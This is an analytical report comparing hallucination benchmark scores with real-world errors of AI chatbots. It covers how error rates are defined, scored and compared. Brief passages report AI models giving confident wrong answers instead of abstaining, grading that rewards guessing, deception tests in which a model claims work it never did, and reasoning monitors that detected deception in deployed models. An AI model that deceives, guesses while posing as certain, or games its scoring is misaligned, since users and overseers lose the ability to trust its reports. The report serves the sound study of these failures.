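# Hallucination benchmarks and the errors seen in deployed AI systems

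## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call this hallucination. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) traces the word's use in the study of machine-written text to 2017, when the task was turning tables of data into sentences. The term now covers almost any false or baseless output.

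Developers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, and they report that it is becoming rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false statements on open-ended questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newest model makes substantially fewer factual errors than the one before. But the number of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, typically citations of nonexistent cases, passed 2,000 in 2026, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), which draws on a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris business school.

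Both things can be true, because a running total can only rise. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that new court cases per quarter fell during 2026. But the court cases are a different kind of evidence from the benchmark scores. They are field evidence, meaning evidence from AI products as people use them, or from documents that people made with them. To tell whether the two kinds of evidence disagree, we first need to know what each counts as an error and what the number of errors is divided by.

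### Kinds of error

Norman and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of hallucination. They define it as any statement, made without qualifying language, that a human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Apart from including incoherence, this is close to the ordinary broad sense of a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

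That sense joins two faults that can occur separately. A *factual error* is a statement that is false about the world, whatever sources the model had. An *unsupported statement* is one that the cited or supplied source does not back, even if it is true. One question that Norman and colleagues used in their tests was "Can I register to vote on election day in California?" The correct answer is yes. If a model says yes but links to an official page that lists only the opening hours of polling stations, its answer is true but unsupported. If it says no and links to an outdated page that also says no, its answer is supported but is a factual error. If it says that it does not know and suggests asking the county elections office, it makes neither mistake. That response is an *abstention*, a term that also covers declining to answer.

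*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended before the 2024 Paris Games, and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Both kinds of error give the user a wrong answer, but the paper separates them because they need different fixes. Looking up current information would correct the Olympics answer, whereas a model that invents things to fill a gap in its knowledge needs to learn not to.

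A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist, and anyone with a database can check for one. A real source cited for a claim it does not contain is harder to catch, because someone has to read the source. HalluHard, a benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, scores the two failures separately. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 38.6% to 7% on whether the reference exists, and from 83.9% to 29.5% on whether the source supports the claim. Counting only fabricated citations would therefore miss most of the errors that remained with web search.

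Abstention changes what a falling error rate means. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
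| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Each of the last three rows is called the "hallucination rate" somewhere. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, divides them by questions attempted, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, divides them by questions not answered correctly. A plainer name for this last measure is the *wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate*. The newer model has a lower rate on all three measures, but the drop is about two thirds on OpenAI's measure and less than a third on the one in *HalluLens*. The newer model also answers slightly fewer questions correctly than the older one, so its lower rates don't come from knowing more facts. It declines to answer about half the questions,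 while the older model almost never declined.

An error is a lie only if the speaker presents as true something they have reason to think false. OpenAI measures errors and deception separately, and its deception tests use tasks in which a model may, for instance, claim to have done work it never did. Falling error rates are still evidence about honesty, because a model that guesses in a confident tone instead of abstaining misrepresents how much it knows.

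### Counting by claim and by response

A chatbot's answer usually contains several factual claims, so there are two ways to count errors. The *claim-level error rate* is the share of factual claims that are false. The *response-level error rate* is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim, and it is normally much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* makes the same point in a note to its figures.

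Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false and that each response makes ten independent claims. The chance that all ten are true is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The same model therefore has an error rate of 2% per claim and about 18% per response, if a response counts as an error when it contains at least one false claim.

Assuming independence is fairly pessimistic, because false claims tend to cluster. A model that has misidentified a person, for example, will also get the birthplace and career wrong. With ten claims per response and a 2% claim-level rate, the response-level rate can range from 2%, if every claim is false in the responses that contain errors, to 20%, if no response contains more than one false claim.

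In OpenAI's chart of errors on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims are incorrect, and a response contains 7.2 correct claims on average. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart's response-level figure is 4.8%. Part of the reason is that this figure counts only responses with a *major* incorrect claim, and errors clustering in the same responses probably accounts for some of the rest. The response-level rate in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* counts responses with any error, so the two rates are not directly comparable, although they have nearly the same name.

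The response-level rate also depends on the length of the response. If the model with the 2% claim-level rate halves that rate to 1% while its responses grow from ten claims to twenty, its response-level rate stays at 18%. This is realistic, because the HalluHard researchers found that models which reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error, as The Decoder reports. The gap between the improvements in the two rates can be larger for very long answers. If the claim-level rate drops from 10% to 2%, a fall of four fifths, the share of fifty-claim responses with an error drops from 99.5% to about 64%, a fall of about a third, again assuming independence. Someone who compared a benchmark scored by claim with a field audit scored by response would therefore see much slower progress in the field, even if the model behaved identically in both.

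Who checks the answers also varies. OpenAI measures both rates for GPT-5.2 with a *grader model*, a language model that assesses whether another model's answer is correct or supported. It gives the grader web access and acknowledges that graders make mistakes. In field evidence the checker is more often a judge, an opposing lawyer, a journalist or an auditor, and a judge writes about an error only after somebody has noticed it.

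### Three senses of "benchmarks overstate progress"

People who say that benchmarks overstate progress may mean any of three things.

The first, about *level*, is that errors are more frequent in use than on benchmarks. One possible cause is what *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, calls factual instability. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, so a model with a low headline error rate can still be unreliable when people phrase questions in their own way. Error rates can also be higher in testing than in use. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and it warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than the true rates in production.

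The claim about *trend* is that errors fall more slowly in use than on benchmarks. Error rates measured at a single time can't test this, however large the gap between benchmark and field. The comparison also depends on whether the fall is measured in percentage points or in proportion. A fall from 20% to 10% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 10% to 5%, but the same in proportion. Proportional change is the fairer comparison when the starting points differ.

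The claim about *consequences* is that more errors do damage, because people use and trust the systems more. What counts here is the number of *uncaught errors*, meaning errors that a user accepts and passes on or acts on. For a given period:

uncaught errors = answers given × share of answers with an error × share of those errors that users accept

Improving the model lowers the middle term. The other two depend on how many people use the system and how carefully they check its output.

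None of the three claims implies either of the others. The invented figures below show each claim holding while the other two fail. In every row, users accept one error in five, and each arrow points from an earlier year to a later one.

| What holds | Error rate on the benchmark | Error rate in use | Answers given | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 10% → 5% | 20% → 10% | 1 million → 1 million | 40,000 → 20,000 |
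| Trend only | 20% → 5% | 10% → 5% | 1 million → 1 million | 20,000 → 10,000 |
| Consequences only | 10% → 5% | 10% → 5% | 1 million → 10 million | 20,000 → 100,000 |

In the "level only" row, the benchmark shows half the actual error rate in both years, but it measures the improvement correctly, and the harm halves. In the "trend only" row, the benchmark began as a deliberately hard test, and developers then improved their systems faster on it than on ordinary questions. Errors in use are never more common than the benchmark indicates, but it overstates how quickly they have declined. In the last row, the benchmark is exactly right in both years, but five times as many errors get through.

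Something like the pattern in that last row may be happening with academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature* and not peer-reviewed, which found that the newest models almost never cite nonexistent sources. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, cautions in the article that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The use of older models also affects comparisons of trends, because a benchmark score describes one model, usually a new one, while errors in deployed systems come from every model people use.

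### The argument in premises

The case that benchmarks overstate progress can be set out like this:

1. Error rates on hallucination benchmarks have fallen.
2. Errors in use have not fallen as much.
3. The difference is not an effect of counting.
4. Harder questions and greater reliance explain the difference.

Therefore, benchmarks overstate progress.

The phrase "errors in use" can mean the rate of errors or the number of them. If it means the rate, the argument is about level and trend, and supporting it requires measuring the same kind of product repeatedly with the same method. If it means the number, the argument is about consequences, and a rising count of incidents is relevant even if each new model is more accurate than the last.

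To show that the difference is not an effect of counting, one would have to compare claims with claims, false statements with false statements, and rates with rates. Field evidence often makes this difficult. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It gives a number of cases but no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. An audit of biomedical papers, described in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, found that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. This rate covers all papers, including those prepared without a language model. It could have risen because models got worse, because more authors used them, or because authors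 checked less.

The two parts of the proposed explanation, harder questions and greater reliance, have different effects. If people ask harder questions than benchmarks contain, errors will be more frequent in use, which is a difference in level. A difference in trend would require the questions to get harder over time, as they might if people give more demanding tasks to models they have come to trust. Greater reliance doesn't change the error rate, but it increases the number of errors that nobody catches.

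## Hallucination benchmarks and how far their error rates have fallen

Error rates on hallucination benchmarks have fallen, but how far depends on the test, because the tests measure different things. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall a fact, Vectara's leaderboard tests whether it can summarise a document without adding anything, and AA-Omniscience uses specialist questions and deducts points for wrong answers. Unlike some developers' own tests, none of the three uses questions from real users' conversations.

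### Short factual questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, when models had become too good at older question sets such as TriviaQA. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the final set contains only the 4,326 questions on which the two annotators agreed.

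A grader model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three scores follow:

overall correct = correct answers ÷ all questions

correct given attempted = correct answers ÷ (correct + incorrect answers)

F-score = 2 × overall correct × correct given attempted ÷ (overall correct + correct given attempted)

The F-score is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In 2024 GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% wrongly, and abstained on 35%. Their F-scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0, even though GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers.

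GPT-4o's 61% error rate is a poor measure of how often it was wrong in ordinary use, because the annotators threw out questions that were easy for the GPT-4 models. Wei and colleagues checked whether the remaining questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. The Claude models also scored low, which suggests that the questions are hard for language models in general.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the set was lopsided, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions on which sources disagree. They also removed questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and ended up with 1,000 questions. Because cleaning made the test easier, they favoured hard questions throughout, discarding ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0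 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could all answer.

On the corrected set, GPT-4o got 63% of questions wrong and GPT-5 got 44% wrong, a relative fall of 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got 44% wrong and had the best F-score, 55.6. Claude Opus 4 got only 16% wrong, because it attempted about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 54% of the time, the same as GPT-5. Someone worried about false statements would prefer Claude Opus 4 here, but its F-score, the benchmark's headline number, was 28.3, compared with 52.3 for GPT-5.

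These scores are from September 2025, before any of the current leading models came out, and they measure only what models can recall without searching. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools get nearly everything right, so a SimpleQA score for a model without search doesn't show how accurate a product that searches will be. Google's search summaries are one such product, and others have since tested them on the same questions.

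A good score on short questions also doesn't guarantee accurate long answers. Wei and colleagues left that question open. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested it by asking 16 models the same factual questions in isolation and within a longer query. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but fail to give the same date when writing about his life. Such mismatches were systematic. Accuracy also varied with a question's position in the query, and runs of correct or incorrect answers tended to continue.

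In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues introduce their own short-question test, PreciseWikiQA, and note that SimpleQA, unlike theirs, tests whether answers are true in absolute terms. Under their narrower definition of hallucination, some wrong SimpleQA answers would count only as factual errors. But they agree with SimpleQA's makers on the main finding that models often answer wrongly when they should abstain.

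### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, an AI company, has run a leaderboard since 2023 whose test requires no knowledge of the world. Each model summarises a set of articles. A second model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then assesses whether each article supports its summary.

hallucination rate = summaries with unsupported content ÷ summaries written

This rate is the share of summaries that contain at least one statement the source text doesn't support, so a summary fails even if the model adds a true fact from memory.

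The original test set for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had 1,000 articles, and the leaderboard's description still refers to short documents. Vectara replaced the set in November 2025, explaining that hallucination rates on it were low and that models had kept improving until their scores were close together. The new set has more than 7,700 articles and includes longer and more complex texts, according to a summary of Awadallah and Mendelevitch's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Two secondary sources, DEV.co and AI CERTs, respectively report that the articles range from 50 to 24,000 words and that the best rate on the day of release was 3.3%.

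The same models had higher hallucination rates on the new set of documents. Their progress on short articles in the old set was real, but it had not made their summaries of long and difficult documents as reliable. Neither set gives a model's general hallucination rate for summaries, and differences between scores from before and after November 2025 mostly reflect the change of documents.

The automated judge also makes these error rates less certain. Any such judge will pass some bad summaries and fail some good ones, and when the best models fail only about 3% of the time, its mistakes could account for a good part of the differences between them. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Vectara staff, developed another automated judge, FaithJudge, alongside HHEM. They still found that models given a document frequently added unsupported information or contradicted it.

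### Knowledge tests that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In the first version, a language-model agent wrote 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. A grader model marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The two headline measures are:

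net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

"hallucination rate" = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero in the net score, which ranges from −100 to 100. The second measure is the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, which is easy to misread.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions correct and a net score of 20. The net score subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage correct, so the model answered 37% of all questions wrong. It failed to answer 43% correctly, and in 86% of those cases (37 ÷ 43) it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This 86% is its hallucination rate, which can be misread as the share of all its answers that were false.

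The table repeats the calculation for later leaders. Every figure in the wrong-answer column is calculated. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's current leader on the test, the share correct is also calculated, from its net score and hallucination rate. All figures are subject to rounding.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
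| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1, August 2026 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 46 | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 54 | 5% | 11% |

The August figures come from Artificial Analysis, the September ones from its *AA-Omniscience* and the last two rows from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Scores on the new version, launched in October 2026, are not directly comparable with those on the old one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It drops the questions that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published, corrects some others and adds some new ones.

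Scores on the first version rose quickly. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so it answered at most 65% of questions correctly and, given its net score, at most about 21% incorrectly.

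Much of the rise in net score comes from models knowing more. Between April and September, the share of questions that the most accurate model answered wrongly fell from 37% to 24%, a drop of about a third. Its wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate fell only from 86% to 73%, about a seventh, because that rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and a more knowledgeable model has fewer of those. The drop in wrong answers is closer to what a user would notice.

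A very low wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model answers most questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

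The range of 22% to 94% attributed to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 can't be interpreted without its denominator. The figures may measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If so, a model at 94% that answers half of the questions correctly is wrong on 47% of them, and the range is not a share of all answers.

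### Why grading can reward guessing

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, proposes an explanation for why models give wrong answers instead of abstaining. It starts with pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not learned. The paper proves that producing valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, in the sense that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

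Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but the paper argues that the way benchmarks award points discourages this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 10% sure of a birthday would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying that it does not know. Because guessing never scores worse than abstaining, developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

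The paper proposes stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a model with confidence *c* can expect *c* − 9(1 − *c*) points from answering, which is positive only if *c* is above 90%. The paper recommends using this scoring in the mainstream tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, since a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others.

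The size of the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience v1.1 by 68 to 59. On the net score, which uses a one-point penalty, Gemini wins by 54 to 46. With a nine-point penalty, Gemini scores about 17 and Claude about −130. Wei and colleagues discussed the same nine-point penalty for SimpleQA in 2024, and every model they tested would have scored below zero under it.

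The leaderboard results are what one would expect if developers had trained their models for tests that reward guessing. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model of April 2026 and left only about 6% of questions unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and attempted 99% of the questions. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) observed that OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mainly to accuracy, and Anthropic to low hallucination rates.

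Weak models also guess. GPT-4o-mini attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions in 2024 and got 9% right. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, even though its developer faced the same benchmarks as everyone else. The incentive to guess is probably real, but a developer can choose to train against it.

A rival explanation is that models are bad at telling when they are guessing. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. An overconfident model would give many wrong answers even on a test that penalized wrong answers. Better grading would then help only if training also improved the model's estimates of its own accuracy.

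Gemini 4 Carbon is the best evidence that high accuracy doesn't require constant guessing. On a version of the test that is harder for most models, it answers about the same share of questions correctly as GPT-5.5 did, but gets about 5% wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. This is consistent with the paper's claim that models guess because of how they are graded, not because of a technical limit, but it doesn't show that grading was the cause. Testing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

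Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the remedy. Its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate, so guessing no longer always raises a model's score. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, an extra guess raises the index only if it is more than about 77% likely to be right.

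### Reasons to doubt the decline

The most obvious worry is that later models may have trained on SimpleQA's questions and answers, which OpenAI put online in 2024. Haas and colleagues say it is hard to tell better recall from overfitting to the benchmark's quirks. But leaked answers can't explain the drop in SimpleQA errors from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, because they would raise the share of correct answers, and the drop came from the newer model abstaining more often.

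Leaks of the published questions can't explain most of the fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, which was 13 percentage points between April and September. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the 6,000 original questions. If GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of those, as it was overall, a later model that had memorised all 600 answers would gain about 4 points. The private questions are safer but not completely secure, because they pass through the developers' systems whenever Artificial Analysis runs the test.

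Artificial Analysis also compared public and private questions when it launched v1.1. Across 86 models, scores on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The company had removed the old public questions, so the models had had little or no chance to train on the new ones. The close match is therefore only weak evidence that training on public questions doesn't raise scores, but it does show that the two groups are equally hard, which will make it possible to detect leaks later.

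Another problem is that some reference answers are wrong. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and on others reputable sources contradicted each other. Grading can also be too strict. In one case, a model gave 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. When Haas and colleagues resolved conflicts between sources and allowed a margin on numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model.

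Faults of this kind usually make models look worse than they are and tend to hide progress. If a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 5% while 3% of its correct answers are marked wrong, the measured rate falls from about 13% to about 8%, a drop of 38% instead of 50%. Correcting the faults partway through can mislead anyone following the trend, because it lowers the measured error rate all at once. Leaks can also interact with wrong reference answers, since a model that reproduces the wrong answers has probably memorised them.

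Saturation is harder to dismiss. A test is saturated when it has become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Saturation ended the usefulness of TriviaQA and led to the replacement of Vectara's articles and many of the AA-Omniscience questions. Scores from before and after a replacement are not comparable, so no single test covers models from 2023 to late 2026. Saturation is a sign of progress, since a test becomes too easy only when models have learned to pass it, but the progress is on the old questions, and the Vectara leaderboard shows that little of it may carry over to harder material.

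Replacing easy questions with ones that particular models failed makes those models look worse than they would on a random set, and makes other models look better by comparison. *SimpleQA Verified* used GPT-4o as one of three models to pick its hard questions. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, while GPT-5's was 1.8 points higher, so the gap between them grew from about 12 points to about 17. Cleaning the data may explain part of that increase, but selection probably made the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 look larger than it was. The original questions had also gone through a filter of GPT-4 answers, so even the 12-point gap may be somewhat too large.

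## Error rates on real user conversations

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use questions chosen by their creators. Developers can instead test models on prompts that people have already typed into a chatbot. These tests fall between benchmarks and field evidence because the questions are real, but the model usually writes new answers for the test, and a grader model checks them instead of the person who asked.

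### Ordinary ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its safety tests of GPT-5, sets out the basic method. OpenAI samples prompts that are representative of real ChatGPT conversations and has each model answer them with web browsing on. A grader model with web access then picks out the factual claims in each answer, checks them, and classes any errors as major or minor. In August 2025 OpenAI published these results for two new models and the two they replaced:

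| | o3 (older) | gpt-5-thinking (newer) | GPT-4o (older) | gpt-5-main (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

False claims fell by 65% in the first pair, whose models reason at length before they answer, and by 26% in the second, whose models answer quickly. Responses with a major error fell further, by 78% and 44%. The newer models also made fewer claims per response, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong, but this explains little of the improvement in the reasoning models. The table's figures imply that o3 made about 1.1 false claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 0.34.

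The card also has benchmark results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking, which can be compared with the improvement on ChatGPT prompts. On SimpleQA without web access, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%, a relative drop of 13%. With or without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and on FActScore, which asks for biographies. The drop on ChatGPT prompts was 65%, so SimpleQA understated the improvement in use and the two long-answer benchmarks somewhat overstated it. OpenAI had concentrated on reducing errors in long, open-ended answers when it trained GPT-5, which may be why the improvement was largest on the long-answer benchmarks.

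These error rates depend on the grader's accuracy. OpenAI had people check claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

The claims OpenAI used to check its grader probably weren't a random sample. If they were, an agreement rate of 75% would be far too low to support a false-claim rate of 4.5%. But the grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as false, so to disagree with it on 25% of a random sample, people would have had to reject at least another 12% that it had accepted. That is unlikely if the grader finds more errors than people do. OpenAI more likely checked a set with an unusual number of doubtful claims, in which case we can infer little from the 75% about the grader's accuracy on ordinary ones.

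The tests also cover only factual errors, not unsupported statements.

### GPT-5.2 and the change in level

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described the same kind of test for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It shows the results in charts, and the values below for that card are second-hand, from an article by Lyubimova on the website Aigazine. "GPT-5 Thinking" is the model that the August card calls gpt-5-thinking.

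| Model | Card | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking's rate of false claims fell by three quarters between the two cards, while its rate of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of older models, so their scores may vary slightly from those at launch. These changes are not slight, and either a more accurate version of the model or an easier set of prompts should have lowered both rates.

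An increase in the number of claims per response would explain the lower claim-level rate. In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, of which 0.34 were false. If the grader counted 31 claims per response in December, the same 0.34 false claims would give a rate of 1.1%. The count could rise this much if the grader split sentences into smaller claims or if the model wrote longer answers. OpenAI set reasoning effort to the maximum for the results in its GPT-5.2 announcement, and longer reasoning can produce longer answers. But neither change would explain why major errors became more common. That would take harder prompts or a grader that counted more errors as major. The December card doesn't mention any change to the prompts or the grader.

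The false-claim rates in the August and December cards are not comparable. Between the August figure for GPT-5 and the December figure for GPT-5.2, the rate falls from 4.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 82%. When both models' figures come from the December card, the drop is 27%.

Even that smaller improvement was not steady, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. As a result, GPT-5.2's improvement is larger when measured against GPT-5.1 (34% fewer responses with a major error) than against GPT-5 (21% fewer). OpenAI's announcement compared it with GPT-5.1 and reported that responses with errors were 30% less common. The system card makes a weaker claim, describing GPT-5.2 as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors.

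GPT-5.1's step backwards may also have been limited to answers written with web search. Mashable, citing OpenAI's documentation, gave average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These rates fall with each model and appear to be response-level rates without browsing. If so, browsing cut GPT-5.2's rate by nearly half, to 5.8%.

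With browsing, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims are false, and 5.8% of its responses, or about one in 17, contain a major error. A person who asked ChatGPT one question a day would get such a response about every two and a half weeks. The two rates imply that an average response makes at least 7.25 claims (5.8 ÷ 0.8). The true number is probably higher, because some false claims are minor and some responses contain several false claims.

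The relevant error rate depends on how a person uses the answer. The claim-level rate is roughly the risk for someone who takes a single date from it, and the response-level rate is the risk for someone who pastes the whole answer into a report.

The card's best-looking result has the same problem. OpenAI used another model to pick out prompts in five fields, including law, finance and current events, and found a hallucination rate below 1% in each with browsing on. If "hallucination rate" means the share of claims that contain errors, as it does in the August card, the share of answers with an error would be considerably higher.

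The GPT-5.2 card also includes one measurement from live use, though of deception rather than factual error. Before release, OpenAI gave the model to some users and ran automated monitors over its reasoning. The monitors looked for several kinds of deception, including invented facts and citations, and for final answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. They found deception in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

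GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on a test with missing images, although live traffic showed an improvement. OpenAI asked the models questions about images it had removed and counted how often they answered anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the time and GPT-5.1 34% of the time. OpenAI attributes part of this to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to point out that the image is missing. With looser instructions, GPT-5.2's rate was 54% and GPT-5.1's was still 34%. The test and live traffic presumably differ because few users ask about a missing image and insist on a number.

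### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026 OpenAI switched to a different set of prompts for its published results. According to figures in circulation, GPT-5.4 makes 33% fewer false claims than GPT-5.2 and gives 18% fewer responses with errors. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations and gives no method or data for these figures, so they deserve less weight than the rest.

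OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI chose these conversations to focus on cases where errors harm users. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

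The phrase "23% more likely to be correct" can be literally true only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since no more than 100% of GPT-5.5's claims can be. OpenAI may instead mean that false claims were 23% less common. In that case, if errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would need to make roughly a quarter more claims per response for the share of responses containing an error to fall by only 3%. Each response would then give users more information but contain almost as many errors.

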